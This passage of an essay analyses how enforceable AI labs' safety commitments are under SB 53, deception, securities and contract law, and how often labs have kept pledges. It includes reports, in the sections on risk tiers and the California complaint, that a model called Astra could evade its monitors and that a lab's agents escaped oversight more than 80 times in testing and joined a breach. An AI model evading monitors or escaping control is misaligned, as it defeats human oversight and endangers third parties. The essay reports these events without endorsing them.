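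OpenAI could argue that the alignment and monitoring results in Astra's system card were a sufficient summary, because the statute doesn't require a tier number. The framework also requires tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A court might accept this argument, but readers would have learned more if OpenAI had assigned a tier. Tier 2 describes a model that can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and to assign a tier, it would have had to decide whether Astra did so reliably enough for Tier 2.

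Even if the Midas Project is right, the fines might be small. Three releases, each missing a tier for each of the three risks that have tiers, would make nine violations and at most $9 million in fines.

California doesn't appear to have acted on the missing tiers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which drew on a POLITICO story. He sued the company in November, but the case's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

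### Misleading the public

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models in secure environments with constant oversight. The complaint says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the breach that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of giving investigators little beyond public information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

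OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He may have relied on older laws because SB 53 provides only a fine for a broken framework, while the unfair competition law lets a court order a company to change. That law also carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each person misled as a violation, the penalties for misleading 10,000 people could reach $25 million.

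Deception law also helps regulators because it applies to any public statement, including a blog post or an interview. The federal version bans statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is investigating and has not found that either company deceived anyone.

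Privacy policies are a precedent for holding companies to standards they set themselves. Companies mostly wrote these policies voluntarily at first, and the FTC treated a broken promise in one as deception. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. In 2004, the FTC also accused Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, of changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data that customers had provided under the old ones.

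A lab's safety policy is harder to enforce this way. Gateway's customers could show that they had given up data because of a promise, but few people buy a chatbot subscription because the company has promised to pause at some future threshold. The FTC would also struggle to show that the lab had deceived anyone if it meant the promise when it made it and later withdrew it openly.

Labs' candid warnings can be used against them too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, quotes executives at five AI companies on the dangers of their own technology, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Private plaintiffs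 can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge, which may be a serious obstacle. But the suit gives labs' lawyers a reason to want executives to say less about risk.

### Misleading investors

Once a lab sells shares to the public, its investors can sue over false statements as well. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under American law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue over an important misstatement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies with traded shares get some protection for honest forecasts, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering.

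Safety claims can fall under securities fraud rules. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. An AI lab could face a similar case if it told investors it had run a particular test on every model when it hadn't. But courts usually dismiss lawsuits based on vague reassurances, so a lab that says only that it is committed to safety runs little risk.

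Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Investors can recover money if a hidden safety failure lowers the share price, but openly dropping an expensive safeguard may raise the price. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its safeguards truthfully but very little reason to keep them. The company can also protect itself against investors' claims by warning of the danger. The advocacy groups' complaint cites an amended version of Anthropic's filing, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

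### Why a policy is seldom a contract

A contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something in return for the other's promise. A lab addresses its safety policy to the world and asks for nothing in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court did enforce a public promise, but that company had offered £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Readers knew how to accept that offer and what they would get, whereas a safety policy specifies neither.

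Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A researcher who turned down another job because of Anthropic's pause commitment might try this argument. The company would answer that its policy had always said it could change, so nobody could reasonably have relied on it staying the same. Even a court that sided with the researcher would be more likely to award money than to order Anthropic to pause.

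Injury claims are another way to hold a lab to its policy. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person or company that volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim alongside claims of defective design and failure to warn. People can sue only after they are injured, so these claims come too late to stop a dangerous release.

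A lab can make its promise binding by writing it into an agreement with someone who has the power and motive to enforce it. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it needed state officials' approval to restructure. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the concessions he obtained, including a commitment to prioritize safety. The agreement covers the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI can't abolish the committee as easily as it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

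### Two sets of documents

When a written promise becomes enforceable, a lab's lawyers have good reason to soften it or move it to a document that isn't. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

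OpenAI's two documents differ most on stopping work. The Preparedness Framework requires development to halt at Critical, but the Frontier Governance Framework has no similar rule at Tier 3. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that development may continue if the risk is acceptable. So if OpenAI had plainly ignored its own halt rule for Astra, it could have argued that it had broken only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework also puts the company's legal department in charge of the update process and says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts.

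The companies give reasonable explanations for the split. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI gives a similar reason and adds that its two documents define danger differently. The Preparedness Framework deals with harms such as thousands of deaths, while the governance framework follows California in starting at more than 50 deaths. The governance framework also has to satisfy European rules, and it applies only to models that the laws cover. Combining the two documents would be awkward, and a lab might hesitate to try an ambitious safety rule if any failure to meet it could lead to a lawsuit.

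The split may protect the labs less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to fit that definition whatever the company calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which would help an attorney general who wanted to enforce both. The ban on misleading statements applies to both regardless. But if a court enforced the voluntary policy, every lab would have a reason to remove the strictest promises from its own.

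Legislators could avoid this by writing some of the rules themselves, much as the European code requires measurable tiers. In the United States, that could lead to a constitutional challenge. Sokhansanj describes a suit in which xAI argues that another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, compels the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. Similar arguments could threaten a law that specified what a safety framework must disclose.

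OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, calls for common legal rules and lasting public institutions rather than voluntary promises alone. The proposal would build federal law on state measures, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's paper of the same title. Those measures rely on frameworks that labs write for themselves. If Congress copied that approach, it would need to decide which of a lab's documents counted.

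## How often AI companies have kept their commitments

If AI labs reliably kept their unenforceable promises, legislators would have less reason to turn them into law. No one has calculated how often labs keep them. Researchers have scored what companies publish about their conduct and how firmly they word their policies, and journalists and watchdogs have documented individual lapses.

### The White House commitments

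In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

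*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They disagreed on about one in four, largely because the commitments were vague, and the whole team then decided those scores.

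The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%).

| When they signed | Companies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69% | 37–83% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% | 37–53% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13% | |

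Signing early probably didn't cause the higher scores. Apart from Inflection, the companies that signed in July are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the most advanced developers. Those six averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first signers' businesses better.

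All 16 companies reported what their models can do, information they also use to sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

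Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. But companies that don't make models for generating images or sound got full marks on all four questions about this commitment. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. The full marks added 13 percentage points to the other companies' overall scores, as much as Apple earned in total.

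Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks. Most companies scored zero either way. Some of them hardly develop models of their own, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. A theft would also hurt the lab itself, so the low marks probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. Still, at least one company published something relevant to each of the three questions about weights.

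Several companies had already said they were keeping their commitments. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty programme but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave the company no point. The researchers would prefer companies to report on each promise six months after making it and explain what they had changed as a result.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

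At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Others joined later. This promise is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the deadline, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish.

At least ten of the original 16 signers had published a frontier safety framework, according to the list in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had not, and the list does not include IBM or Samsung in either group. Of the later signers, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

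Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, which came last in that index, complained that the approach penalises open developers. It told Axios that it releases its model weights and lets customers build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta published one while it was still releasing open models, but it may be a good reason to write a different kind.

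xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft and said it would finish the document within three months, by May 10, 2025. TechCrunch reported that month that the date had passed without any acknowledgement from the company. The final version is dated August 20, so it was 102 days late. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and xAI's Grok 4 model, which came out in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version left them out.

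A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework that promises very little. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about its third place.

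The companies could do much better without inventing anything, since one that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where at least half of the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Any young field would score low, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its rules.

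Stelling's team marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", especially in commitments as important as pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause has kept its word whether it pauses or not. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The team concluded that the frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

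The SaferAI ratings therefore measure how much companies have promised, not how often they keep their promises. A company with a very low score may have no breaches on its record because it made no commitments it could breach. The ratings cover Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before the company dropped its pause commitment.

### Four weaker pledges

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

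Those four changes differ in size. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, says in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic would now only consider a pause if its competitors did the same. This is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic also promises to delay when it has a clear lead. But Nong is right that the commitment became weaker, since Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

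OpenAI's change was smaller. The reviewers objected to its clause about careless rivals, but OpenAI still had its rule on halting development of a Critical model.

According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". According to the written review, Google DeepMind did so, but Meta has "backslid". Google DeepMind's pledge was also weaker to begin with. In its first framework, in May 2024, the company said it would put a model on hold or take additional measures if safeguards weren't ready, so even then it could have chosen additional measures instead of a hold.

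The reviewers also noted that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies reversed their bans on military uses of their models. The bans restricted customers, and the companies could lift them without changing how they manage dangerous abilities. But the reversals are further evidence that a company may abandon a voluntary rule once breaking it becomes profitable.

Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their views could have affected the grades a good deal, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' judgment, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

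All four companies changed their published rules openly, so these were amendments, not breaches. However, all four had also signed the Seoul commitments, which say that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds. A company can't rewrite a joint declaration as it can its own policy, so the Seoul commitment still stands. Each company sets its own thresholds and can move them, which leaves a large gap. But a company that continued past a threshold it still recognised, without adequate safeguards, would break the commitment even if its own policy had changed to allow it.

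### Late cards and other lapses

Some of the clearest cases involve documents that companies published late or never published. The table also includes the item that looks most serious in Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance.

| Case | What the company had promised | What it did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A public report on each significant new model (White House) | Released the model on March 25, 2025, and a short model card on April 16 | The first release was experimental |
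| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | The same | Released the model on April 14, 2025, without a system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | To share evaluation results (its own draft framework) | Released the model on July 9, 2025, and a model card on August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic, model evaluations | Tests every three months (its own policy) | Finished one round three days late | It had used the time to improve the tests |

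The reply OpenAI gave TechCrunch holds up fairly well. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed cover only models more powerful overall than any already released, and GPT-4.1 was not one. OpenAI had not promised customers a safety report for it, though they might still have wanted one.

Google's excuse is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the world when it came out, and the public could use it whatever Google called the release. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline for publishing a report after a launch. A delay of 22 days is therefore hard to call a breach, although people used the model for three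 weeks before they could read about its risks.

xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed those in Seoul, and its draft framework said it would publish results. By the time it released the card, people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks. The adviser's assurance didn't help much, since the promise was to share the results and not merely to run the tests.

Anthropic's lapses are on record because Anthropic reported them. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, it disclosed in its October 2024 review that staff had replaced some of the provisional tests named in the policy without clear rules for recording the change. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the new tests were more accurate and that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, but it was judging its own failures to follow the policy.

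A simple count of known breaches would make Anthropic look worse than labs that had promised less or never checked. A lab that keeps no record of its test dates, for example, can't discover that it ran a test three days late. Until other labs publish reviews like Anthropic's, a longer list of small lapses may well mean that a company is more careful.

### Why there is no overall rate

In the White House study, a missing point means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. If the published documents are accurate, Apple kept between 13% and 100% of its promises, and OpenAI between 83% and 100%. Apple may have kept far fewer promises than OpenAI, or it may just disclose less.

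The documents may also be wrong or incomplete, as Anthropic's were before it noticed that its contractors were using its models without filters. The Future of Life Institute admits it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

Results also depend on which promises a study includes. OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, which covered a period that included the end of its Superalignment team. Its pledge of computing power to that team didn't affect the score because it was not a White House commitment. Whether OpenAI broke SB 53 by leaving out risk tiers is still in dispute, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count it.

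If-then commitments make it even harder to measure how often a lab keeps its commitments. Suppose a lab has made ten, and the conditions for only two have been met. It kept one of those and broke the other. The lab could accurately say that it has broken only one commitment in ten, and a critic could accurately say that it broke half of those that applied, though the critic's figure would rest on only two cases. The conditions for the most important commitments, such as promises to stop training, are met least often.

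Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the promises had changed what companies did. Companies would have reported their models' capabilities, for example, even if the White House hadn't asked them to. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it, or at least what similar companies did without making the promise.

### Responsible Care

That comparison is possible in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American trade association for chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. For more than a decade, the association didn't require outside certification of their compliance.

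In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly.

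Members could still point to falling emissions, because emissions were falling across the industry. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger put the general decline at about 4% a year between 1988 and 2001. At that rate, a company's emissions would fall by about 41% in 13 years (1 − 0.96¹³ ≈ 0.41) even if the programme did nothing. They estimated that members' plants had raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

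The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care had prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The difference is likely because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and damages its whole industry's reputation, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI labs behave similarly, their promises will do more to prevent thefts and embarrassing escapes than harms that fall mainly on other people.

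Penalties may also affect which companies join. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared four trade associations' programmes. Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters, which had the most to gain from a good reputation, but the paper found some evidence that a credible threat of expulsion discourages such companies from joining. The Seoul commitments contain no such threat, and Mistral and Z.ai remain signatories although neither has published a framework.

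The comparison with AI has limits. King and Lenox could study thousands of plants, many outside the programme, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, and nearly all the Western ones have made similar promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but they differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in so many other ways that comparing them would show little about the effect of signing.

The chemical studies also relied on a law that, since 1987, has required American plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to a public register, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. The plants estimate the figures themselves, but members and non-members must report the same information. California will do something slightly similar from 2027, when it begins publishing yearly summaries of the serious safety incidents that AI developers report under SB 53. But the summaries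 will be anonymous, so nobody can use them to compare the labs that made a promise with those that didn't.
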